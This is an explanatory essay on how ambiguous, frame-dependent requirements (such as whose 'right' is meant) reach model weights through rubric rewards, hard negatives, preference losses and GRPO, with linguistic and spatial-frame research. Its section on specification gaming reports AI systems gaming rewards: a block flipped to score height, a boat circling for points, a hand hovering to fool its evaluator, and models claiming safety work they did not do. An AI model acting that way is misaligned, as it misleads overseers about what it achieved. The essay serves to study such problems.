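# Ambiguous specifications in AI training and what penalising deviations from them teaches

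## From a written requirement to a training penalty

Training a machine-learning model changes its weights, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs come closer to what its developers want. The developers therefore have to say what they want. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes specification as the task of conveying this to the system. Here, a specification is the statement they convey, in words, code or examples, of what the model's outputs should be like.

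Some specifications are exact, such as requiring the answer to a sum to match the known result, which a program can check. Many others are written in ordinary language, such as "the reply should be polite", "the plant should be left of the bench" or "the coding agent should change only this file". Such a sentence can leave out what decides whether an output meets it, such as whose left is meant or whose standard of politeness applies. Training goes ahead anyway, because a person or an automated grader still judges each output.

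Requirements of this kind are now common in training large language models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that production systems increasingly use written criteria in training, though those reports often describe this only partly.

### One requirement, four steps

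A requirement reaches a model's weights in four steps: someone writes it down, it becomes a yes/no question about an output, a grader answers the question, and the answer changes the weights. All four steps are easy to see in the system that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They wanted a small language model to give better answers to medical and scientific questions, which often have no single correct answer for a program to check.

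For each question, a stronger language model wrote a rubric, meaning a list of 7 to 20 criteria, working from a reference answer. That is the first step. In the second, each criterion becomes a predicate, a condition that an output either satisfies or fails. Gunjal and colleagues write it as a function $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ that takes a question $x$ and an answer $\hat{y}$ and returns 1 or 0. The third step needs a grader, which can be a person, a program or another model. Theirs was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Finally a formula turns the verdicts into one number, the reward:

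$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights $w_j$ in this formula (distinct from the model's own weights) set how much each criterion counts: 1.0 for "essential" criteria, 0.7 for "important" ones, 0.3 for "optional" ones and 0.9 for "pitfalls", which have the form "the response avoids misinformation". Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each sort and an answer fails only the important one. The reward is then 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76, compared with 1 for a perfect answer. The training algorithm makes answers with lower rewards less likely relative to answers with higher rewards. From here on, "penalty" means any part of a training signal that makes an output judged wrong less likely.

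The method works well enough to explain its popularity. On HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations, the best version beat by up to 31% in relative terms a baseline in which the grader scored each answer from 1 to 10.

### The training signals

Rubric rewards are one way to carry out the fourth step, but the simplest is to use labelled examples, each with an input, a candidate output, and a verdict of true or false. For *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) collected 10,972 pairs of photographs and captions labelled this way and trained three models on part of the set. Error on such labels is usually measured with cross-entropy, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for models that learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If the model gives probability $p$ to "true", the loss is $-\log p$ when the label is true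 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is false. A model that is 90% confident in "true" therefore has a loss of about 0.11 if the label agrees and 2.30 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so a confident answer that contradicts its label produces a large correction.

Contrastive training works by comparison. CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text, learned from matching pairs of images and captions: training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the same batch. Those other captions usually describe something quite different, so the model can do well by checking which objects appear. Rösch, Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conceptual Understanding in Multimodal Contrastive Learning through Hard Negative Samples*, added captions in which a simple text tool had swapped one keyword, turning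 "white cat" into "brown cat". An example altered slightly so that it counts as wrong is a hard negative. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) had earlier proposed a similar method, NegCLIP, which swaps words or phrases within a caption. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) gives the image-to-text half of its loss, which for a single image $v_i$ with caption $t_i$ is

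$$-\log \frac{\kappa(v_i,t_i)}{\sum_j \kappa(v_i,t_j)+\sum_j \kappa(v_i,\tilde{t}_j)}$$

where $\kappa$ measures similarity and the $\tilde{t}_j$ are the altered captions. They appear only in the denominator, so the loss falls as the image's similarity to them falls. The effect can be large. With one hard negative per image, Rösch and colleagues raised accuracy on location words from around 60% to around 90%, on test captions made by the same kind of swap. Nobody looks at the altered captions one by one, though. The grader in this case is a rule: if the tool changed the caption, the caption is wrong.

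Preference pairs dispense with true and false. A grader sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, a separate reward model then learns to give each output a score $r$, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. If the chosen output already leads by 2 points the loss is 0.13, and if the grader had picked the other one it would be 2.13. The scores then serve as rewards for the language model. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and updates the language model from the pairs themselves.

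In reinforcement learning the model produces its own outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that earned more. The reward may come from a reward model, a program or a rubric. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

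$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the push. Gunjal and colleagues used this algorithm with 16 answers per question. If 12 of the 16 earn a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0, each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If only one answer fails, its advantage is about −3.87. When all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the group contributes little to learning. The algorithm therefore depends on differences in reward between answers to the same question, and it weights rare outcomes more heavily. Lambert notes that some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation for this reason.

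### The bench and the plant

A photograph in Liu and colleagues' dataset shows a bench facing the viewer, with a potted plant beside it on the viewer's left. The plant is on the bench's own right, where someone sitting on the bench would have their right hand. Whether the plant is "to the right of the bench" therefore depends on whether right is judged from the viewer's position or the bench's.

The caption "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench" is false from the viewer's side and true from the bench's. A sharper photograph wouldn't settle the matter, because the positions of the plant and the bench are already clear. A grader first needs a frame, which is the viewpoint, standard or range of application that a predicate needs before it is true or false. Liu and colleagues saw this and told their annotators to mark a caption true if it is true from either viewpoint, so this one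 is labelled "true". It would have been labelled "false" under a rule that counted only the viewer's left and right, or one that required it to be true from both viewpoints. All three of the models that Liu and colleagues trained answered "false", which is a mistake under the dataset's rule but correct in the viewer's frame.

The same difficulty arises with things other than benches. *FoREST* (2025), a test of spatial language, includes the sentence "A cat is to the right of a dog", with the dog facing the camera. It lists both "left" and "right" as possible answers to where the cat is from the camera's perspective.

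A labelled example gives the model only a photograph, a caption and the word "true". The either-viewpoint rule was in the annotators' instructions, which a model trained on the pairs alone doesn't receive. A tool that generated hard negatives by changing "right" to "left" would make this caption correct from the viewer's position, but the loss would still treat it as false.

Suppose that, during reinforcement learning, a model describes the photograph 16 times, putting the plant on the left in 12 descriptions and on the right in four, and that the reward is 1 for a correct position and 0 otherwise. A grader using the viewer's frame produces the advantages worked out above, of +0.58 for each "left" and −1.73 for each "right". A grader using the bench's frame reverses every score, so each advantage keeps its size but changes its sign. Training then pushes the model equally hard in the opposite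 direction, and no one can tell from the advantages alone which frame the grader used.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that when a system adds up the points for satisfied criteria, different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward, so the reward may not even identify which criterion failed. Graders can often give reasons for their verdicts. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with written criteria, produces an explanation for each verdict, but its reinforcement-learning experiment uses only the score as the reward. A grader can also return a score between yes and no. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, test one method that uses the probabilities the grading model assigns to "yes" and "no". This could preserve some of the grader's doubt but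 wouldn't reveal its source, since a score of 0.5 might reflect two competing viewpoints or a blurry picture.

People who write rubrics know that missing context causes trouble. Lambert reprints a prompt for generating rubrics that calls for criteria that cover one thing each, can be applied consistently by a grader, and don't rely on unstated context. Gunjal and colleagues likewise want every item to make sense in isolation. This is good advice, but "the plant is to the right of the bench" already seems to comply. It's short, it covers one thing, and anyone with the photograph can check it. A reader who automatically takes "right" to mean the viewer's right has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

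This suggests that when graders settle such a question differently, or settle it without saying so, a penalty for the "wrong" answer can teach a model something nobody intended. That idea needs testing, because a grader who always takes the viewer's side sends a consistent signal even without stating the rule. A model might learn that convention, which may well be the one the developers would have chosen.

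### Why this is not specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for a familiar problem in AI training, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled to hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

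In both cases the requirement was clear, and nobody watching the arm would dispute how high the bottom face was. The reward measured what its designers had written, but they had written the wrong thing. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, from the design specification, which is what the designer builds in. A model games the specification by exploiting a gap between the two. With the bench, the problem arises earlier. The sentence may be just what the designer wanted to say, but it amounts to two different design specifications, and which one applies depends on the grader. A model that says "left" is giving a reasonable answer that some graders will mark wrong, not exploiting a loophole.

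The boundary is less clear for requirements in ordinary language. Shan and Shao describe "linguistic reward hacking", in which a model meets the wording of a criterion but violates its meaning, for example by saying it has ensured safety without doing any of the work. They trace this to ambiguity and underspecification in the criteria, so an ambiguous requirement can lead to gaming. But their definition applies only when the criterion has an intended meaning, and in the bench example there may be none until someone chooses a frame.

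Viewpoint can also matter in ordinary specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. The evaluator's position made the trick possible, but a second camera would have shown everyone that the hand was empty, whereas in the bench example, a second camera behind the bench would not settle anything.

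The repairs also differ. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification, which also requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Each added requirement rules out a way to cheat. A designer could add many conditions about the plant, such as its distance from the bench or its pot size, but two careful graders could still disagree about "right" until the designer specified whose right was meant.

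## What it means for a requirement to depend on an unstated frame

The criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics were functions of a question and an answer, but some criteria, such as the one in the bench photograph example, also depend on a frame. Let $x$ be an output together with the input it responds to (here, the caption and the photograph), and let $f$ be a frame. The predicate becomes $P(x,f)$, which is 1 if $x$ meets the requirement when judged from $f$ and 0 if it doesn't. For the caption that puts the plant to the right of the bench, $P(x,\text{viewer})=0$ and $P(x,\text{bench})=1$.

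Let $F$ be the set of reasonable frames. The predicate is frame-dependent if there is at least one $x$, and two frames $f$ and $g$ in $F$, such that

$$P(x,f)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(x,g)=0.$$

An $x$ of this kind is a contested case.

A predicate is frame-dependent if its truth depends on the choice of frame in even one case, so it can cause no trouble on most data. If the photographer stands behind the bench, facing the same way as the bench, the viewer's right and the bench's right are the same side. A grader could label thousands of such photographs without choosing a frame. The set $F$ can also change from case to case. A ball has no front and therefore no right-hand side of its own, so $F$ for "the plant is to the right of the ball" doesn't include a frame based on the ball's own orientation.

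### Who decides which frames are reasonable

If any frame were allowed, every requirement would be frame-dependent, because someone could always propose a frame in which "right" means "above". Philosophers of language face the same problem and respond by limiting which interpretations count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) restricts ambiguity to "legitimate" interpretations within one language, and *Heaps and gluts* (2001), on vague terms, allows only "admissible" ways of making a term precise. Neither adjective comes with a procedure that a grader could follow.

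The developer who wrote the requirement is best placed to know what it is for, and can shrink $F$ to a single frame by stating that frame. A grader who has only the sentence can't use a preference the developer never stated. The developer can choose only among senses the wording already has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker can declare that "child" meant an immature offspring, not an offspring of any age, because the word already has both senses, but can't make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Similarly, a developer can specify that "right" means the bench's right, but one who announces that it means "within a metre" has written a different requirement.

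Graders also have a claim to choose the frame because they know how people actually read the requirement, but graders who all grew up with one standard of politeness may never notice another. The people who will use the model have to live with a bad choice, but often nobody consults them.

As a workable test, a frame is reasonable if a competent reader who knows the requirement's purpose could adopt it, and other such readers would accept that as a way of following the requirement, even if they would have chosen differently. This test is vague. That hardly matters for the bench, because both viewpoints pass easily, but it matters more for "polite", where there is no obvious limit to the possible standards.

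### Hidden frames in ordinary language

Words such as "I" and "yesterday" are the clearest cases. If one person says "I was insulted yesterday" today and another person says it tomorrow, they say different things. Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of meaning. Content is what someone says on a particular occasion, and it can be true or false. Character is the rule, set by linguistic convention, that determines the content in each context. The word "I" has one character, roughly "the speaker or writer", and a different content for each speaker. Listeners rarely notice that they have filled in a frame, because they can apply the rule without having to decide anything.

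A written requirement is often applied long after it was written, so a word like "now" can refer to either time. Kaplan mentions the answering machine message "I am not here now", where "now" has to be the time of playback, not the time of recording. Suppose a developer writes in March that answers should reflect the law as it stands now, the law changes in June, and a grader applies the requirement in October. An answer based on the new law is correct if "now" means October and wrong if it means March.

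No word in "It's raining" stands for the place where it is raining. The philosopher John Perry argued that the place is still part of what the speaker says, as an "unarticulated constituent". *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* (2005) disputes this. On its account, the sentence is neutral about location, and listeners look for a place only because they care where the rain falls, since that affects who gets wet and whose crops grow. Either way, a grader needs a place before marking the sentence true, just as a grader of the bench caption needs to know whose right is meant. But if the frame comes from the listener's interests, a developer could parse the sentence word by word and never find it. It would be better to ask what a reader wants the answer for.

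Adjectives that come in degrees often depend on an unstated standard. A man who is tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman can be below average height among Dutch men today. Similarly, a reply of 120 words is long for a text message and short for a medical report, so "the reply should be short" depends on the kind of reply. Linguists distinguish "tall" from adjectives such as "bent" and "empty", which need no comparison group because their standard is at one end of the scale. A rod is bent if it has any bend in it. "The log should be empty" therefore leaves a grader less to decide than "the log should be short".

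Taste is harder, and Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, explains why. The examples are "roller coasters are fun" and "this chili is tasty", as against "the chili contains pork", which may also be someone's opinion but concerns a matter of fact. The obvious move is to supply the missing person, and Lasersohn goes through several ways of doing it:

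- If "fun" means "fun for me", then John's "this is fun" and Mary's "no, it isn't" are compatible, like "I'm a doctor" and "I'm not a doctor" from two people. Yet John and Mary plainly disagree.
- If it means "fun for someone", Mary can't sincerely say that the ride isn't fun while knowing that other people enjoy it. In fact she can.
- If it means "fun for people in general", then "this is fun, but most people would hate it" should be a contradiction. It is perfectly sensible, as when a collector happily catalogues paper clips in the knowledge that nobody else would enjoy it.

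Lasersohn's solution keeps the content the same for both speakers and makes its truth relative to an individual, as well as to a time and a possible world. John and Mary then contradict each other, and each is right relative to their own taste. In a footnote, Lasersohn considers replacing the individual with a system of criteria, which is closer to what a company's style guide provides. In *Restricted Quantification over Tastes*, Sassoon drops the individual and treats "the cake is tasty" as true in a context if it is true however we fill in what the context leaves open.

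These theories differ on what happens when two graders give different verdicts on whether a reply is polite. If "polite" contains a hidden "by my standards", the graders have answered different questions, whereas if Lasersohn's treatment of "tasty" also applies to "polite", they have answered the same question and disagree. Neither grader has made a mistake in either case, so asking them to be more careful won't make their verdicts match. The notation $P(x,f)$ is compatible with both theories, because it shows only that a verdict needs an $f$.

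### Six problems that look similar

Two graders can give opposite verdicts for other reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Real requirements often have more than one of these problems.

Some words have two meanings, like "bat", "bank" and "right", which can also mean "correct". A requirement depends on an unstated frame if the verdict still changes once the dictionary sense is fixed. This happens with the bench, because both graders already take "right" in the spatial sense. The entry on ambiguity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a harder example. A customer who orders filet mignon will complain if it arrives raw in a restaurant, but not at the butcher's. The entry gives the phrase one general meaning that leaves open whether the meat is cooked, rather than separate cooked and raw senses. As an instruction, however, "bring filet mignon" gets opposite verdicts on the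 same raw steak in the two places, so it is frame-dependent even though no word in it has two meanings. Generality alone doesn't make an instruction frame-dependent. "Visit an aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister, and everyone agrees that either will do.

A vague term is still vague after its frame is chosen. Even if everyone agrees that "tall" means "tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman", some eighteenth-century Frenchmen are neither clearly tall nor clearly not. One can therefore test for vagueness by stating the frame and looking for borderline cases that remain. "Short" is both vague and dependent on a frame, since a developer can settle on the standard for text messages and still not know whether a 40-word message is short. The two problems differ even if each possible cut-off is treated as a frame, so that the 40-word message is contested between limits of 39 and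 41 words. Hardly anyone would defend one of those limits against the other, and moving the limit affects only the messages in between, whereas switching from the viewer's right to the bench's right reverses the verdict on cases that were perfectly clear.

A label error is a verdict that is wrong under every reasonable frame in $F$, such as "true" for a caption that puts the potted plant on top of the bench. Some annotator mistakes do not produce label errors. An annotator who means to judge from the viewer's side might confuse left and right and mark "the plant is to the right of the bench" as true. That label is correct in the bench's frame, so nobody could detect the mistake from the label alone.

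Missing facts are the easiest to confuse with a missing frame, because people use the word "viewpoint" for both. The simulated robot hand that only seemed, from the camera's side, to have grasped a ball is an example. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe such mistakes with two lists of numbers. One, $\lambda(\xi)$, records how far each feature that the evaluator cares about is present in the behaviour $\xi$. The other, $\epsilon(o)$, records how far the evaluator believes each feature is present after seeing the observation $o$. If $R$ lists how much the evaluator values each feature, then

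$$\text{true value}=\langle \lambda(\xi),R\rangle \qquad \text{feedback}=\langle \epsilon(o),R\rangle$$

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. In the simplest version of the robot example, the entry for "ball grasped" is 0 in $\lambda$ and 1 in $\epsilon$. Lang and Forré propose to model what the evaluator believes and credit the feedback to that. A developer who knows that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball can infer that the evaluator values grasping, and reward real grasping from then on.

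This repair relies on $\lambda$ having a definite entry. It does for the robot, because the hand either holds the ball or doesn't, and the camera affects only the evidence. An entry for "plant to the right of the bench" has no value until someone picks a frame, however well the evaluator can see. So graders are missing facts if more evidence about the same scene would make them agree. Sometimes an evaluator needs skill rather than another camera. Lang and Forré also consider an evaluator who has a complete mathematical proof but can't check it, and the proof is still either correct or incorrect.

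A developer who declares a requirement frame-dependent as soon as graders disagree may be giving up on a question that has an answer. For example, the entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds like one that anyone may answer as they please.

Two clear criteria can also conflict. Suppose a rubric asks for a summary of at most 50 words and also for the name and dose of every drug that a patient takes, and the patient takes 30. A program could check either criterion, but no summary can satisfy both. Asking graders about each criterion separately can show where they disagree. If they agree on every criterion and disagree only about the total, they differ over weights, like the ones in Gunjal and colleagues' reward formula, and not over what either criterion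 means. This is harder to see when a single word covers both criteria. "A good summary" bundles brevity with completeness, so a disagreement about priorities looks like a disagreement about what "good" means. Here the frame $f$ amounts to a set of weights, and splitting "good" into its parts is a better repair than looking for its correct sense.

The line is least secure for the last of the six, disagreement about values. A reasonable test is to have each grader judge the output by the other's standard. Someone used to blunt emails can usually tell that a reply is rude by the standards of a formal office. If both graders can do this and neither objects to the other's standard, they only have to choose a frame. If one of them understands the other's standard but thinks it is wrong, stating a frame will make the labels consistent without settling the argument. "Fair" is a hard case because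 some people would say that a reply can be fair by one standard and unfair by another, with nothing further to argue about, while others think that one of the standards is mistaken. Lasersohn deliberately leaves "good" and "beautiful" out of the theory of taste. Kölbel (2020) defends the idea that aesthetic judgements depend on the judge, but finds the parallel argument for moral judgements much less clear-cut. Anyone who treats "fair" as a frame-dependent predicate is therefore taking a side in moral philosophy, perhaps without meaning to.

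### Three ways to label a contested case

Training data usually has room for only two labels, so someone has to decide what to write next to a contested case. There are three simple policies. A developer can call the case true if it is true under any frame, true only if it is true under every frame, or true if it is true under one declared frame $g$:

$$L_{\text{any}}(x)=\max_{f\in F}P(x,f) \qquad L_{\text{every}}(x)=\min_{f\in F}P(x,f) \qquad L_{g}(x)=P(x,g)$$

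Liu and colleagues collected their spatial captions under the any-frame policy. For the bench and the plant, with each caption judged as a separate sentence, the policies give these labels:

| Caption | Any frame | Every frame | Declared: viewer's | Declared: bench's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant is to the right of the bench | true | false | false | true |
| The plant is to the left of the bench | true | false | true | false |
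| The plant is not to the right of the bench | true | false | true | false |

Here, a caption and its negation are both true under the any-frame policy and both false under the every-frame policy. Only a declared frame gives them opposite labels. Swapping "right" for "left" to make a hard negative therefore turns a true caption into a false one only under a declared frame. Under the any-frame policy, the swapped caption is used as a negative even though it is true by the dataset's own rule, and under the every-frame policy, the original caption was already false.

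People sometimes speak in the way the any-frame policy assumes, though the policy may seem contrived. *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited* repeats a story of Recanati's in which rain has become so rare that detectors stand all over the territory, connected to a single bell. A weatherman in the next room hears the bell and shouts "It's raining!" without knowing where. His statement is true if it is raining anywhere in the territory.

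The story also shows that "not" can be treated in two ways. If a colleague replied "no, it isn't raining", that would naturally mean that it is raining nowhere, so the reply is true only when the original sentence is false under every frame. If "not" works this way in captions, "the plant is not to the right of the bench" should get the opposite label from the original caption, which makes it false. In the table, the negated caption is instead judged separately from the original and is true. Ordinary speech supports this treatment too, since when Mary says that the roller coaster isn't fun, she isn't claiming that it is fun for nobody. Instructions to accept a caption if it is true from either viewpoint don't specify which treatment of "not" annotators should use.

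The every-frame policy resembles supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness. On that theory, a statement is true if it is true on all admissible ways of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Applied to frames, the theory makes the bench caption neither true nor false, so a supervaluationist would not label it either way. "The plant is either to the right of the bench or not to the right of it" is still true, because it is true from both viewpoints. The labelling policy allows only "true" and "false", so the contested caption is labelled "false", like captions that are false from every viewpoint. Cross-entropy then penalises a model for answering "true" to the contested caption just as it would for a caption that puts the plant on the roof.

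The theory has critics even with its third option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a sentence may be true on all its readings without being true itself, because logicians normally fix a sentence's meaning before applying logic to it. This objection supports declaring a frame before judging whether the sentence is true.

Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, sorts ambiguous sentences in a similar way, into those true on all readings, false on all, and true on some but false on others, and examines what happens when someone combines them. In one example, Lewis recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis relied on each belief in different situations and never believed all three at once. A dataset pooled from graders with different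 frames has much the same problem, since it may be inconsistent even if each grader is consistent.

The any-frame policy can pass a caption that mixes viewpoints if it is applied to each criterion separately. For example, a caption might say that the plant is both to the right of the bench and not to the right of it. A grader who holds one viewpoint fixed for the whole caption will find it false from either viewpoint, so the any-frame policy labels it false. If the grader splits the caption into two criteria, as rubrics do, and applies the policy to each, the caption passes both. Speakers occasionally want such a mixture. The entry on vagueness mentions "non-toxic ant poison", which is harmless to people and deadly to ants. But a developer who wants answers to keep to one viewpoint throughout has to say so, because separate criteria won't enforce it.

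Wording can also swap the policies without anyone noticing. Suppose annotators answer "Is this reply rude?" and say yes if it is rude by any reasonable standard. A reply then escapes the penalty only if it is acceptable by every standard, which makes this the every-frame policy for "not rude". In symbols,

$$L_{\text{every}}(\text{not }P)=1-L_{\text{any}}(P).$$

That may be what the developer wants, since a cautious company might prefer replies that nobody could reasonably find rude. But if another team asks "Is this reply acceptable?" and also tells its annotators to say yes when at least one standard allows the reply, the two teams will give opposite verdicts on every contested reply, even though their instructions sound the same.

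Who decides which frames are reasonable matters more under some policies than others. Adding a frame to $F$ can only change any-frame labels from false to true, and every-frame labels from true to false. With a long enough list of standards for politeness, almost every reply is polite under the any-frame policy and almost none is under the every-frame policy. Labels under a declared frame $g$ stay the same whatever else is in $F$. But a declared frame needs a fallback for cases where it doesn't apply, such as the right-hand side of a ball, and whoever uses the labels has to know which frame the developer declared.

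## Left and right

With spatial words, a developer can list the possible frames of reference and compute what each one implies. Given the positions of the plant, the bench and the camera, and the direction the bench faces, a program can check whether "the plant is to the right of the bench" is true in each frame. This has let researchers measure which frame people use when nobody specifies one, and which one models have learned in training.

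### Three kinds of frame

The linguist Stephen Levinson concluded from studies of more than forty languages that speakers use three main frames of reference to locate one object by another. Liu and colleagues illustrate them with a chair. An intrinsic frame takes its directions from the chair, so "behind the chair" means on the side with the backrest. A relative frame takes them from a viewer, so "behind the chair" means farther from the viewer than the chair is. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings, as in "north of the chair". In the bench example, the bench's right is intrinsic and the viewer's right is relative.

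English speakers seldom use absolute directions, such as north, for things the size of a chair. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Aboriginal Australian language, use only absolute directions. A requirement containing the word "left" has no direct translation into that language.

The relative frame leaves more open than it seems to. The viewer may be the camera, or it may be a person in the scene whom the speaker is addressing. And when the reference object is a ball, which has no front of its own, the speaker has to lend it one. Lee and colleagues describe three conventions for doing this, each preferred in a different language:

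| Convention | Front of the ball | Left of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected (English) | side nearest the viewer | viewer's left |
| Translated (Hausa) | far side | viewer's left |
| Rotated (Tamil) | side nearest the viewer | viewer's right |

An English speaker and a Tamil speaker can both judge from the camera's position and still disagree about which side of the ball is its left. So "use the viewer's frame" is a complete instruction only if everyone also shares a convention for left and right. These conventions are preferences, not strict rules. Hausa speakers can also use the English convention, though it may confuse their listeners.

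Speakers of the same language also differ. Liu and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Edmonds-Wathen at a school on Croker Island in Australia, where children described line drawings of a person and a tree. Speakers of Standard Australian English preferred the relative frame for "in front of" and "behind", while speakers of Aboriginal English preferred the intrinsic one. A developer who hired annotators from only one of these groups would get consistent labels and no sign that the other group would have labelled the drawings differently.

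### What people do when nobody names a frame

To build their dataset, Liu and colleagues showed an annotator two photographs containing the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop. From a fixed list, the annotator picked a spatial relation that was true of one photograph and false of the other. At least three more people then judged each caption without seeing the original label. The team dropped a caption if fewer than two-thirds of these judges agreed with the label, which cut the collection from 12,809 captions to 10,972.

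The judges followed the either-viewpoint rule. Liu and colleagues considered enforcing a single frame, but thought this would be difficult in practice and would make the data unnaturally narrow, because different people use different frames for a scene.

This choice made it possible to see which frame the captions relied on. Among 616 true statements about left and right, 518 (84%) were true in the viewer's frame, 68 (11%) in the object's own frame and 30 (5%) in both. A grader who accepted only the viewer's left and right would reject the 68 captions that were true only in the object's frame, even though a person wrote each of them and other people accepted it. That share could be quite different among other groups, since 91% of the annotators were native English speakers and all had been to university.

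Captions that mention a person were also more likely to use the object's frame (16% of 198, compared with 9% of the rest; p ≈ 0.005). This may be because a person has an obvious front and a left and right hand.

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 examples on which annotators had disagreed. About 30 involved mistakes, and the others were genuinely ambiguous, so a developer who treated every disagreement as an error would have been wrong about most of this sample. Only some of the ambiguity was about frames. "In front of" and "at the side of" can depend on which way an object faces, but "near" and "close to" produced a lot of disagreement because they are vague. People disagreed least about relations such as "inside" and "part of".

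The published dataset makes the problem look smaller than it was. When two new annotators labelled 500 of its captions, they matched the official labels 95.4% of the time, but the team had already removed the captions that caused the most disagreement. Liu and colleagues also released the unfiltered version for anyone who wants to study the disputes.

The paper's model scores are now out of date. The best of the four models reached about 70%, where guessing would give about 50%. One experiment is still interesting because it tests whether a model benefits from learning about frames. Liu and colleagues labelled true left/right captions with the frame that made them true, and trained a small model called ViLT to predict that frame. ViLT did this poorly, but after further training on the ordinary true-or-false task, its accuracy on left/right captions was 59.2%, compared with 54.2% for a copy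 that had skipped the frame labels. They didn't compare it with a copy given the same amount of extra training on some other label, so part of the gain may have come from the extra training itself. Still, the result fits the idea that the word "true" alone leaves out information useful to the model.

It isn't always possible to tell from a caption which frame its writer used, and 30 of the captions fitted both. To find out which frame people were using, Goyal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Rel3D*, gave online workers a relation such as "person to the left of car" and asked them to move two objects around a virtual room until it was true, without mentioning frames. The workers then saw the finished scene from a different viewpoint and said whether the relation still held. A "yes" meant they had used the car's left, which doesn't change when the camera moves, and a "no" meant they had used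 the observer's left. The dataset treats "to the left of" as two separate predicates, one for each frame.

Workers don't need to know what a frame of reference is to use this method. It only sorts answers into those that depend on the viewpoint and those that don't, so it can't distinguish every possible frame. But it showed that people's choice of frame varied with both the object and the relation. When people used the intrinsic frame for "left" with an object, they tended to use it for "right" too, with a correlation of 0.79, but the correlation between "in front of" and "behind" was only 0.4. For some objects, such as a camera, the choices for "in front of" and "behind" were very different. Goyal and colleagues suggest that what people do with an object may affect the frame they choose.

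### Which frame models default to

Lee and colleagues designed a test called COMFORT in which the frames give different answers. Its computer-generated pictures show a basketball circling a car, a bench or another object with a clear front, in steps of 10 degrees, while a woman stands nearby facing right. A model has to answer a question such as "Is the basketball to the right of the car?", either alone or after a phrase such as "From the woman's viewpoint".

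To see which frame a model's answers fit, Lee and colleagues compared its probability of answering "yes" with an ideal curve:

$$\lambda(\theta)=\frac{\cos\theta+1}{2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the basketball's direction from the car and the direction that counts as "right" in a given frame. The curve is 1 when the ball is exactly to the right in that frame and 0 when exactly to the left. The researchers rescaled the probabilities to offset the models' tendency to answer "yes", then calculated their typical distance from the curve (the root-mean-square error, multiplied by 100). The frame with the lowest error fits the model's answers best.

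When the question didn't mention a viewpoint, six of the nine models fitted the camera's frame best and the other three showed no clear preference. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an error of 35.1 for the camera's frame, 50.9 for the object's and 51.3 for the woman's. Its preference for the camera's frame came mainly from "left" and "right". For "behind", its errors for the camera's frame and the object's were almost the same (38.3 and 36.7), so it had no single default for all spatial words.

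The models couldn't easily switch viewpoints. GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time when the question specified the camera's viewpoint, but all nine models were close to the 50% expected from guessing when it specified the object's or the woman's. Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in 109 languages. In Tamil, its answers fitted the English convention (error 40.4) better than the one Tamil speakers prefer (55.2), and the same happened in Hausa (41.0 against 53.0). Machine translation of the questions may have contributed, but whatever the cause, a Tamil speaker using the model would have got answers that followed the English convention.

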